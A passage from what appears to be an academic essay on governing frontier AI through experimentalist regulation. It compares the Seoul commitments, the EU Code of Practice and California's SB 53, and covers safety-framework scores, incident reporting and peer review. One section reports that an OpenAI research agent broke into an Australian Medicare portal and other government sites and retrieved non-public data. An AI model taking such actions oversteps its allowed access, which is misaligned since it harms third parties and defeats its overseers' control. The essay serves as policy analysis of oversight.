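Environmental groups and other outsiders could nominate experts to the working groups and comment on the guidance. They could also attend meetings when they had specific expertise. The directive separately required member states to encourage all interested parties to take part in planning for each river basin.

Sabel and Zeitlin, drawing here on research by the legal scholars Joanne Scott and Jane Holder, show how the participants made their measures. They were writing in 2007, eight years before the deadline, so they could not show that the rivers became cleaner. Water policy also has an advantage that few other fields share, because officials can sample a river every year and track their progress once they agree on an indicator.

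### Three statements of the goal for frontier AI

At least three existing texts could be read as framework goals for frontier AI: the commitments companies made in Seoul, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and the Californian law SB 53. This is an interpretation, since their drafters did not describe them that way.

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) lists three outcomes: companies are to manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, be accountable for doing so, and be appropriately transparent to outsiders. Each company sets thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. In the extreme, it promises not to develop or deploy a model if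 it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

Each company sets its own thresholds. It may define them by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by other factors. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, and explain how it arrived at the thresholds. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. In principle, an outsider could check a company against its own thresholds, but there is no common threshold for comparing two companies. According to the UK government, 27 nations at the summit agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. The European and Californian texts of 2025 nevertheless left the thresholds to developers.

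The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments. The published text lists the companies but no drafters, so it does not show how much of the wording came from officials and how much from the companies. More companies joined later, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 signatories.

The Code's safety chapter is much more detailed. It commits providers to a framework for ensuring that the systemic risks from their models are "acceptable" (the text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). Every signatory must examine four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental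 rights.

Each provider again decides what is acceptable, though with less latitude than at Seoul. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also justify why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case, for example, its tests missed some of the model's capabilities. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers apply their own pre-determined criteria. They may express their estimates in numbers or in words, so two providers could both rate a risk "moderate" and mean quite different things.

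The Code does come close to a shared measure in two places, one of which concerns the theft of models. Every signatory's security goal must cover outside attackers without state backing, which the glossary describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Two companies could test their defences against that attacker and compare the results. The Code has nothing as concrete for biological weapons or loss of control.

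The other is the requirement that frameworks and model tests be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of the field, beyond best practice. Because this standard is relative, a better test at one company can raise the requirement for the others. The Code also recognises that a provider may find a more efficient method that is equally safe or safer, and that such a method merits consideration for wider adoption. This is consistent with experimentalism. However, the standard has little force until somebody compares the methods to find out which are at the forefront.

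SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines that risk more precisely than the other two texts define theirs. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

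SB 53 defines the harm but leaves each developer to decide which capabilities could lead to it. The developer's framework must describe how it defines and assesses its own thresholds, and the legislature's stated aim is greater transparency. In this respect the law is closer to Europe's 1985 Environmental Impact Assessment Directive than to the Water Framework Directive. The 1985 directive requires member states to have a procedure for assessing projects before authorising them. Sabel and Zeitlin report disagreement about whether it worked. Andrea Lenschow called it one of the worst implemented pieces of environmental legislation, while Scott and Holder saw recent signs that assessments could turn officials away from certain projects, and some evidence that having to consider alternatives made a difference. A duty to follow and publish a procedure can therefore affect decisions, but it is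 weak evidence that anyone has agreed on what those decisions should achieve.

SB 53 also has the most traceable origins. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* names State Senator Scott Wiener as the bill's author. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill by Wiener in 2024 and convened a group of experts, and SB 53 sought to implement the recommendations they issued in June 2025. Another analysis from the California Legislature lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source.

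### Whether these make one framework goal

There is a respectable case for treating the three texts as a single goal. In the policy brief *From Code to Compliance*, written with Lisa Soder, Prović (2025) finds an "almost remarkable consensus" among international frameworks for the most capable models. They all involve risk management, model tests, cybersecurity and some outside scrutiny, and the Code deliberately builds on them. The brief describes the frameworks as converging on goals but differing in methods, which is close to what an experimentalist would want. Prović works at the AI Office, which supervises the Code, but SB 53, which came after the brief, fits the same pattern.

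The texts differ over which developers they cover, which harms matter and how much harm is too much, so the pattern is looser than it first appears.

| | Seoul commitments | Code's safety chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Companies that chose to sign | Signatories whose models may pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training computation | Developers with a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and annual revenue above $500 million |
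| Harms covered | "Severe risks", with no list | Four named risks, plus others the provider identifies | Mass casualties or very large property damage, by three listed routes |
| Point at which a risk is too great | "Intolerable", as the company defines it | Not "acceptable", as the provider defines it | Not fixed; the law defines only which risks are "catastrophic" |

Because of these differences, a developer could satisfy one text and still have most of its work to do under another. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network. The Code covers this if the model makes large-scale, sophisticated attacks significantly easier. SB 53 probably does not, because its cyberattack clause applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Similarly, a model that was very good at manipulating voters would concern a signatory to the Code,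 but California's definition would cover it only if it led to deaths, injuries or property damage in one of the listed ways.

Different lists of harms would matter less if some body were reconciling them. Member states had one directive and one forum for working out what it meant, whereas developers answer to at least three centres, none of which has authority over the others. The theory allows several bodies to share the role of the centre, but only if they coordinate. The three texts are best described as a common template for writing down which capabilities a developer is concerned about, where its thresholds lie and what it will do when a model reaches them. The template makes developers' plans easier to compare, but it doesn't establish how safe a model should be or how to tell whether it is that safe.

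The theory expects a goal to start out vague, and "good water status" was just as vague in 2000, so vagueness alone is not a fair objection. The important difference is that national officials then defined "good" together, in working groups whose guidance applied to all of them, whereas each developer mostly defines "acceptable" for itself. By this standard, the Code is the strongest of the three candidates. It names common risks and requires measurable tiers, and the AI Office could use the frameworks it receives from providers to develop common guidance. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended that the Office provide ongoing guidance.

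Agreeing on a measure is also harder for AI than for rivers. California's figure of 50 casualties is precise but almost useless as a measure of progress, because until a catastrophe happens every developer has the same score, including one that has merely been lucky. Developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well a model does on tests of dangerous skills or how long its safeguards hold out against skilled attackers. One developer might set its cyber threshold at breaking into a simulated company network, and another at finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software. If both report that their models are below the threshold, they still can't tell how their models compare.

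Outsiders have tried to supply a common scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers and finds many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the current median. This suggests that developers have chosen different routes and have a good deal to learn from each other, as experimentalists would hope. But the scores rate documents, so a better-written promise would raise a company's score more readily than a safer model would. Neither the developers nor a public authority agreed to the scale.

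Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that European law has fixed its categories too early. "General-purpose AI" was a legal invention with little history in research, and the AI Act treats "systemic risk" as a settled property of a model, although specialists still dispute this. Regulators who see risk that way will default to technical tests and overlook the institutions and settings in which people use the model. She would prefer provisional categories with regular review. The Code partly meets this objection because it requires signatories to take account of the software around a model and monitor it after release. Her warning about premature definitions still stands, and it applies to measures too. A shared test adopted too soon could draw every developer's attention to the same narrow set of dangers, which is why experimentalists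 want measures to be revisable.

### Who drafted the Code

When an aim is as open as "acceptable" risk, whoever fills in the details has a great deal of influence. In experimentalist theory, the centre and the local units should not fill them in alone. Sabel and Zeitlin expect both to admit new participants whose views they come to see as indispensable to full and fair deliberation. In their European cases, consumer groups, patients' organisations and charities have a regular place.

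On paper, the drafting of the Code was unusually open. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the four working groups and write the text. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an opening session on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, civil society, universities and other organisations, and Verfassungsblog puts the eventual number of stakeholders above 1,400. The chairs published three drafts before the final version. Participants could comment in meetings or in writing, and the Commission counted 354 written submissions on the first draft. Prović points out that traditional standards bodies usually allow less public input, and that their fees can exclude smaller organisations. The brief also warns of tokenism, in which organisers invite people mainly for appearances.

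Model providers, as the Code's "main addressees", also met the chairs in dedicated workshops during each drafting round. The European Commission held these workshops under Chatham House rules, which allow attendees to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. It gave the other participants high-level minutes. Member states had their own meetings too. By the third draft, the European Commission reported that the chairs also planned to invite civil society organisations.

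Campaigners thought industry had too much influence on the Code. An investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) objected that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. In June 2025, the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The academic paper *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also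 concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code. It adds that legislators introduced the provisions on general-purpose AI late and left them underspecified, so the Code's drafters had more to decide.

Privileged access is well documented, but its effect on the text is harder to establish. Prović notes that earlier drafts contained protections for whistleblowers, while the final version only refers to an existing EU directive that probably would not cover employees in the United States. Lobbying could explain this change, but so could legal limits on what a code under the AI Act may contain. The chairs mention "challenging legal constraints", and on the day of publication they asked the Commission for a separate reporting channel for whistleblowers. Companies did not win every argument, since the final text still obliges signatories to let outside evaluators test their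 models in many cases, a provision that Verfassungsblog calls controversial.

Experimentalists want local units to help set goals because those units know things the centre does not, so they do not see industry involvement as a defect in itself. The committees of the Montreal Protocol consisted largely of people from the industries that used the chemicals. But others need to be able to challenge what the companies claim. If a provider tells the chairs that a test is unworkable, a rival or an academic may know that it works. High-level minutes that conceal who spoke make such claims harder to challenge.

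### Technocracy and public scrutiny

Sabel and Zeitlin raise an older objection to their own theory, which would apply even to a process free of lobbying. Democracy requires that citizens jointly write the law as well as be equally subject to it. Experimentalist rule-making seems to fail this requirement because elected legislatures do not approve the rules in the usual way, and because the rules are developed by a technical elite that may present its own interests as impartial expertise.

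Sabel and Zeitlin leave the first charge largely to political theory. They answer the second by pointing to peer review, in which experts must publicly defend their choices against other experts who have done things differently. This exposes technical judgements that would otherwise go unquestioned and gives outsiders alternatives to point to. Sabel and Zeitlin claim that peer review unsettles established authority, starting with that of the experts, in ways that may make it easier to rebuild democracy, though they do not claim that it is democratic in itself.

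Their best evidence comes from European employment and social policy. The European Employment Strategy began as an exchange among officials, who mainly consulted unions and employers. Once governments were comparing their policies publicly, other groups demanded to take part. A network of Swedish charities set out to break the unions' and employers' monopoly, and in 2003 the government invited it to a separate dialogue. In Britain, EU criticism of an over-centralised plan against social exclusion led the responsible ministry to set up regular talks with anti-poverty groups. Belgium and Denmark strongly resisted such involvement in employment policy, and in 2003 member states diluted a Commission proposal to encourage it. These examples are clearer evidence that outsiders gained access to officials than that they changed policy.

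The reply also depends on the scrutiny being public. Sabel and Zeitlin call transparency the precondition for everything else, and they cite the European Food Safety Authority, which was putting the minutes of all its board meetings online and opening some meetings to the public. The drafting of the Code partly met this condition. The chairs published the drafts, so campaigners could attack them, but campaigners could not see most of what companies said in the workshops. The Seoul commitments left even less for the public to examine. SB 53 is the easiest to defend against the charge that Sabel and Zeitlin set aside, since an elected legislature passed it and advocacy groups helped bring it about, although it leaves the technical choices to developers.

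Civil society's place is less secure once the texts are in force. Under the Seoul commitments, a company must explain how "if at all" it involves governments, academics, civil society and the public in assessing its risks and its framework. The Code recognises the importance of engaging expert or lay representatives of civil society, and lists community consultations as one way a provider may gather information, but providers can choose others. Environmental organisations had a stronger position in European water policy, where they could nominate experts to the groups that decided what "good" meant.

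## Developers' discretion and the reports they owe in return

An open-ended goal leaves many decisions to whoever carries it out. In Sabel and Zeitlin's experimentalist cycle, local units have this freedom on the condition that they report regularly. A national water authority, for example, has to report its failures as well as its successes, or its neighbours may spend years on a method it has already found useless.

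AI developers could build frontier models more or less as they liked because hardly any law dealt with such models, and duties to report came later. They did not get their discretion in exchange for reporting, so describing it as part of a bargain of this kind is an after-the-fact interpretation. This matters in practice because a centre that grants autonomy can threaten to take it back from a unit that doesn't report, whereas governments have to get reports from companies that were already free.

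### A safety framework as a local plan

A developer's safety framework is the closest equivalent in frontier AI to a member state's plan for its rivers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example. The details below come from the version that Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

OpenAI decides which dangers to track and sets thresholds for them at two levels of capability, High and Critical. A danger qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A few of the thresholds are numerical. A model reaches one of the thresholds for speeding up AI research if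 it produces an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

Next, OpenAI tests its models for these capabilities. Testers can easily underestimate a model if they prompt or equip it less skilfully than a determined user would, so the framework describes several ways to draw out its full abilities. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report.

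A model that reaches a threshold needs safeguards. OpenAI wants to limit misuse by detecting harmful use, restricting some access to vetted users, and making the model resist jailbreaks (attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help). Staff describe the planned measures in a Safeguards Report. The framework lists "potential safeguards" for High models without committing OpenAI to any of them. It details how to protect High models from theft, but not Critical ones.

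OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the reports, judges how much risk remains and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the decision and can do so without the group, but the board can reverse it. OpenAI also commits to halting further development at Critical thresholds, but does not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.

This plan sets out the order in which OpenAI will take its decisions and who will take them. It is much less clear about how good a safeguard has to be. To an experimentalist that isn't necessarily a fault, since local units are supposed to choose the means. But OpenAI would then have to explain in its later reports which safeguards it chose and how well they worked.

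### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had kept their promise at Seoul to publish one. They used 65 criteria, in four equally weighted groups, from a scheme by Campos and colleagues that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling's team scored each company on each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for exemplary treatment. A firm promise received a higher score than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores.

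Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20, the median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. The table's final column gives the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
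| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

Companies did best at describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent on this. Other good governance practices were scattered across companies. Anthropic has an executive responsible for its policy, and G42, an Emirati company, has a management committee for AI risk, but the median company scored zero on each of these measures.

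Companies scored lowest on analysis and evaluation. No company stated what probability of severe harm it would consider unacceptable. None set a figure for how well its safeguards against misuse must work, such as the share of jailbreaks that may succeed. Nine companies scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk they had not already listed. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 per cent.

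Stelling and colleagues suggest that the gap in governance exists because developers have not adopted practices, such as risk committees and internal audits, that banks and airlines worked out long ago. They suggest that the gap in analysis may exist because the methods have not been invented yet. In the experimentalist cycle, comparing frameworks could therefore spread Anthropic's or G42's governance arrangements quite quickly, but it might reveal only that all twelve companies are guessing at how to measure the risk from a frontier model.

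The researchers conclude that current frameworks work better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. An experimentalist would accept only part of the criticism behind this conclusion. A phrase like "as appropriate" is tolerable if the company later reports what it did and why. On some criteria, the researchers also gave credit for outside audits in place of firm promises. The missing risk tolerances are harder to excuse, because a company that never stated a limit cannot show that it stayed within it, however candid its reports are.

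The scores don't measure whether companies keep their promises. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card despite having committed to share test results. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. On 16 of the criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capability. This may show that the leading developers have something to learn from the others, or only that ambitious promises are easier to make when a company is under less pressure to carry them out. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which finished third. The ranking also depends on which evidence is considered. Meta came out one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The assessment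 covers a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

### What developers report

Planning alone may not keep a company improving for long. In 1989 Massachusetts began requiring firms to plan reductions in their use of toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans, and thirteen other states adopted similar laws. Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen (2015), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, cite a study by Lori Bennear which found that the planning cut toxic releases by 30 per cent, but only for six years after a state adopted its law. They infer that planning uncovers some improvements, but that firms keep improving only if they must also act on their plans and report the results.

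The most familiar report in frontier AI is the system card, or model card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe how the model was tested and what the results were. For major releases, OpenAI promises to disclose what it tested, what it found in each risk category and why it decided to release the model. The Google DeepMind framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed contained no commitment to publish test results. The researchers left system cards out of their scoring, partly because the cards describe a model at one moment and vary in detail even within one company.

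Risk reports, which Anthropic introduced with the 2026 version of its policy, are broader. They are meant to explain how its models' capabilities and safeguards together determine the overall level of risk. Developers also write reports for their own managers and directors, such as OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports. These internal reports may improve the company's decisions, but other developers cannot learn from them.

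A more uniform reporting channel grew out of the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has invited companies to answer a common questionnaire on how they apply the code, and it publishes their answers. The answers mostly describe practices in prose, so a reader may learn that two companies both test for cyber risks without learning whose model is more dangerous.

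Developers must make some reports to the AI Office under the Code of Practice and to the public under SB 53. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. Breaking a precise promise is easier to prove than breaking a vague one, so the fine could give lawyers a reason to keep the next framework vague.

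Both texts also require developers to report serious incidents. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, so governments need to hear about the harms that occur. SB 53 sought to implement that report's recommendations. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) set out the reporting deadlines in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The Code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. SB 53 allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours for safety incidents.

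These duties cover some failures, but none of the reporting channels produces a common indicator of how safely different developers operate. Norway's offshore oil industry has had several such indicators for decades. Since 1996 firms there have recorded every hydrocarbon leak of more than 0.1 kilograms per second, the rate above which dangerous accumulations easily form. The regulator has published the industry-wide trend every year since 2001, along with other warning signs. In 2006 it surveyed wells belonging to seven operators and found damage to 18 per cent of the double barriers that separate wells from the surrounding rock. It then added a traffic-light rating of wells to its annual report.

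Choosing the right indicators took time. The Norwegian regulator, now called Havtil, writes in its *RNNP 2024 summary report* that the industry had traditionally relied on measures such as the frequency of injuries that kept people off work, which cover only a small part of safety. Sabel and colleagues cite BP's Texas City refinery, where a very low injury rate misled the company about the danger of a major accident before a fire killed 15 people in 2005. AI developers could make the same mistake if they agreed to track something easy to measure, such as how often a model refuses a harmful request, and took it as evidence about catastrophic risk.

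### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

An incident in 2026 shows how far reporting still depends on the developer. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) to research public spending on medicines. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from a national health institute and turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. It also wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* the deputy prime minister, Richard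 Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity. The company began that review after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and began to deal with the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute took nine days to hear of it.

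Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date. OpenAI failed in two ways during those 84 days. For up to eight weeks it did not know what its agent had done, and for at least another four it knew but did not tell the agency. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second period, because such deadlines normally run from when a company learns of an incident. To shorten the first, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents better.

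OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This defence has some merit, because early accounts can be wrong. Marles at first said that the agents' contacts with three other government sites appeared normal, but OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government sites. Still, an agency can start looking for a security flaw before anyone has established all the facts, and without the email it might never have looked. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted this before a parliamentary inquiry, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

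On 16 September OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that users or developers did not intend, along with six cases. The Medicare breach was not among them. OpenAI puts cases that affect a third party on what it calls its "Slow Track", which Tom's Hardware explains as a security measure. Delaying publication makes sense because a public notice could lead attackers to an unfixed vulnerability, but this doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the system's owner.

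The legal deadlines might not have helped Australia much. The breach threatened nobody's life, so it would probably have fallen outside California's 24-hour rule. It might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, but the developer would have reported it to the AI Office in Brussels. The Australian government is now considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome this.

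Experimentalists also want incident reporting to do more than warn the victim. In the system that Sabel and colleagues describe, people register failures that could be precursors of a catastrophe, trace their causes, then alert others who may face the same hazard and make sure that both current operations and the next generation of designs change. OpenAI registered the Medicare breach and eventually told the owner. Its published cases are a first step towards alerting other developers, but OpenAI decides what they include and when to publish them.

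Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had "learned our lesson" and that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Under the earlier test for policy learning, this counts as an observed result and a declared change of belief. A change to the Slow Track would count as the changed rule. Political pressure would still be a strong rival explanation, however, because Kwon was speaking to angry politicians who were considering a new law.

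The case also shows why simple counts of incidents would mislead. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, after a search that it says costs over $500,000 a day. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no similar cases involving Australian government websites. Its agents may have behaved better, or it may have searched less. Unless companies search in comparable ways and report how much they have searched, those that search most thoroughly will tend to look the most dangerous.

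### Rival firms as local units

In the European cases that Sabel and Zeitlin describe, the local units are bodies such as national ministries and regulatory authorities, which have a public mandate to pursue the goal. Governments sometimes conceal embarrassing results, but developers have much more reason to do so. A developer that admits to a failure may lose customers to a rival, a risk that a ministry reporting polluted rivers does not face. The admission may also become evidence against the developer, as OpenAI's email could, since the Australian government is examining whether the breach was a crime.

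Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework and the version of Anthropic's that they assessed let each company judge its safeguards partly by its competitors' practices. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own model would add little risk, so it might lower its requirements. Clauses like these could lead a company to lower its standards because a competitor's are worse, whereas experimentalists expect comparison to raise standards because local units copy whoever is doing better.

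Experimentalists have a reply, because they have studied regulated firms as well as governments. Sabel and colleagues argue that uncertainty reduces the informational advantage that regulators have usually assumed firms hold and exploit. If a firm does not understand the hazards either, it has less to hide and more to gain from finding them jointly. Firms in one industry also share suppliers, and a disaster at one firm damages the reputation of all. But Sabel and colleagues acknowledge that capable firms may prefer to build their own reporting systems and keep their techniques to themselves, and that weaker firms may not want outsiders to see their vulnerabilities.

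Their main evidence comes from Norway, where both sets of pressures were present. In 2011 the oil industry's trade association and the major operators began to study why leaks had become more frequent again. They examined the 33 leaks between 2008 and 2012 that firms had investigated thoroughly. Equipment failure caused about 20 per cent of them, and manual work on the equipment caused 60 per cent. Most of the errors in manual work happened during preparation, for example when someone used an outdated drawing. No single firm would have had enough leaks to see this pattern clearly. The association and the operators used the findings to write a common guideline and a standard questionnaire for investigating accidents.

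However, participation was voluntary, and no firm had to use the questionnaire or respond to another firm's incident. Some companies kept their managers out of the industry's forums on well incidents because they feared for their reputation or considered details of their management systems proprietary. Others decided only at the last moment how much they would let the forum publish. The regulator could have made participation and response compulsory, but it dealt mainly with each operator separately. A dangerous influx of gas at the Gullfaks field in 2010 involved failures of information management strikingly similar to those behind a near-disaster at the Snorre A platform in 2004. Sabel and colleagues conclude that such private efforts are fragile without a regulator's support, and in 2015 they were unsure whether Norway's would last.

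Their examples of stronger arrangements come from American industry. Nuclear plants must report all potentially dangerous events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission alerts every other operator to the hazard, and peer reviews then examine how the operators responded. In a programme for airlines, employees who report their own departures from procedure receive lenient treatment. A committee of the airline, the employees' union and the regulator decides what to correct, and the regulator makes the final decision if they cannot agree.

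These cases show that rival firms can be local units, but they give much less support to a system in which firms choose what to report, as much of the reporting in frontier AI still works. Frontier AI is also a harder case than offshore oil. Oil companies sell much the same product, so a company that explains how a valve leaked reveals little that would help its rivals win customers. An AI developer that explains how its agent got past a defence may reveal what its newest model can do. Oil workers are also among the first to die in an accident, and they have strong unions and a legal right to stop dangerous work. AI developers' staff have no comparable position. The frameworks of Anthropic and G42 scored 90 per cent for protecting employees who raise concerns, but most of the others scored very little.

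Frontier AI seems to have enough incidents to learn from. The Norwegian study of only 33 well-documented leaks changed the industry's understanding of their causes, and OpenAI alone has notified three times as many organisations. To learn from these cases in the same way, developers would have to investigate them using the same questions and give their answers to a body that also receives their competitors' answers.

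## Peer review among developers, institutes and outside evaluators

People learn little from a collection of incident reports until someone compares them. In the experimentalist cycle, peer reviewers do this, and they also hold the people they review to account. Learning and accountability can conflict, because people who expect to suffer for what a review uncovers have a reason to hide it.

### How comparison could teach developers something

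Suppose two developers both report that their safeguards against biological misuse withstood 40 hours of attack. One developer hired specialists who knew how the safeguards worked, and the other used volunteers. Anyone who saw only the two figures would rate the safeguards equally.

For a reviewer to do better, both developers would have to describe their tests in the same way, including who the attackers were. The reviewer would need enough expertise to see why this matters and enough access to check it. The second developer would have to explain why it thought volunteers were good enough. If the explanation was poor, someone would need the authority to change that developer's plans or the test that all developers use. Each of these conditions has a place in Sabel and Zeitlin's account of the experimentalist cycle, though experimentalists do not set them out as a checklist.

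The duty to give reasons can have practical effects. Sabel and Zeitlin cite research by Burkard Eberlein on European electricity markets, where national regulators compared market designs such as the British and Scandinavian ones. Eberlein found that the regulators' council pressed the companies it dealt with to justify their positions and then to adjust them.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

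In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. A very similar failure had begun 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there realised in time what was wrong, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

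American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the same year as the Three Mile Island accident. The title of Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the utilities' view that a disaster at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them.

INPO sends a team to each plant every year or two, including experienced staff on loan from other utilities. The team spends about two weeks watching people operate and maintain the reactor, and compares what it sees with INPO's written standards. It presents its findings to the utility's managers, who must respond with a plan to fix the problems. The next team checks whether the plant has carried out the plan. Teams also check that plants have acted on the lessons of incidents elsewhere in the industry. In Rees's account, some of the strongest pressure came from closed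 meetings of chief executives, where INPO showed them how their plants ranked.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns of American reactors fell by well over half during the 1980s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was only partly responsible, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also became stricter after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO's reviewers also didn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, despite years of INPO visits.

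Rees also shows that INPO depended on the regulator behind it. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the top executives soon left.

The utilities had a major advantage over AI developers because most utilities were not direct rivals. Each sold electricity in its own territory at prices that public authorities controlled, so it could tell another utility how to avoid a shutdown without losing customers. INPO also kept its evaluations from the public, which made it easier for plants to be candid but meant that outsiders had to trust that the reviews were good.

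### The Open Method of Coordination

European governments tried peer review where nobody had INPO's power over the participants. At a Lisbon summit in March 2000, EU leaders adopted the Open Method of Coordination for politically sensitive fields such as employment, poverty and pensions, where they did not want uniform European laws. They would agree on guidelines and, where appropriate, indicators and targets. Each government would then write a national plan or report, and committees of national officials would review these together. Governments also ran separate exchanges of good practice, which they also called "peer review".

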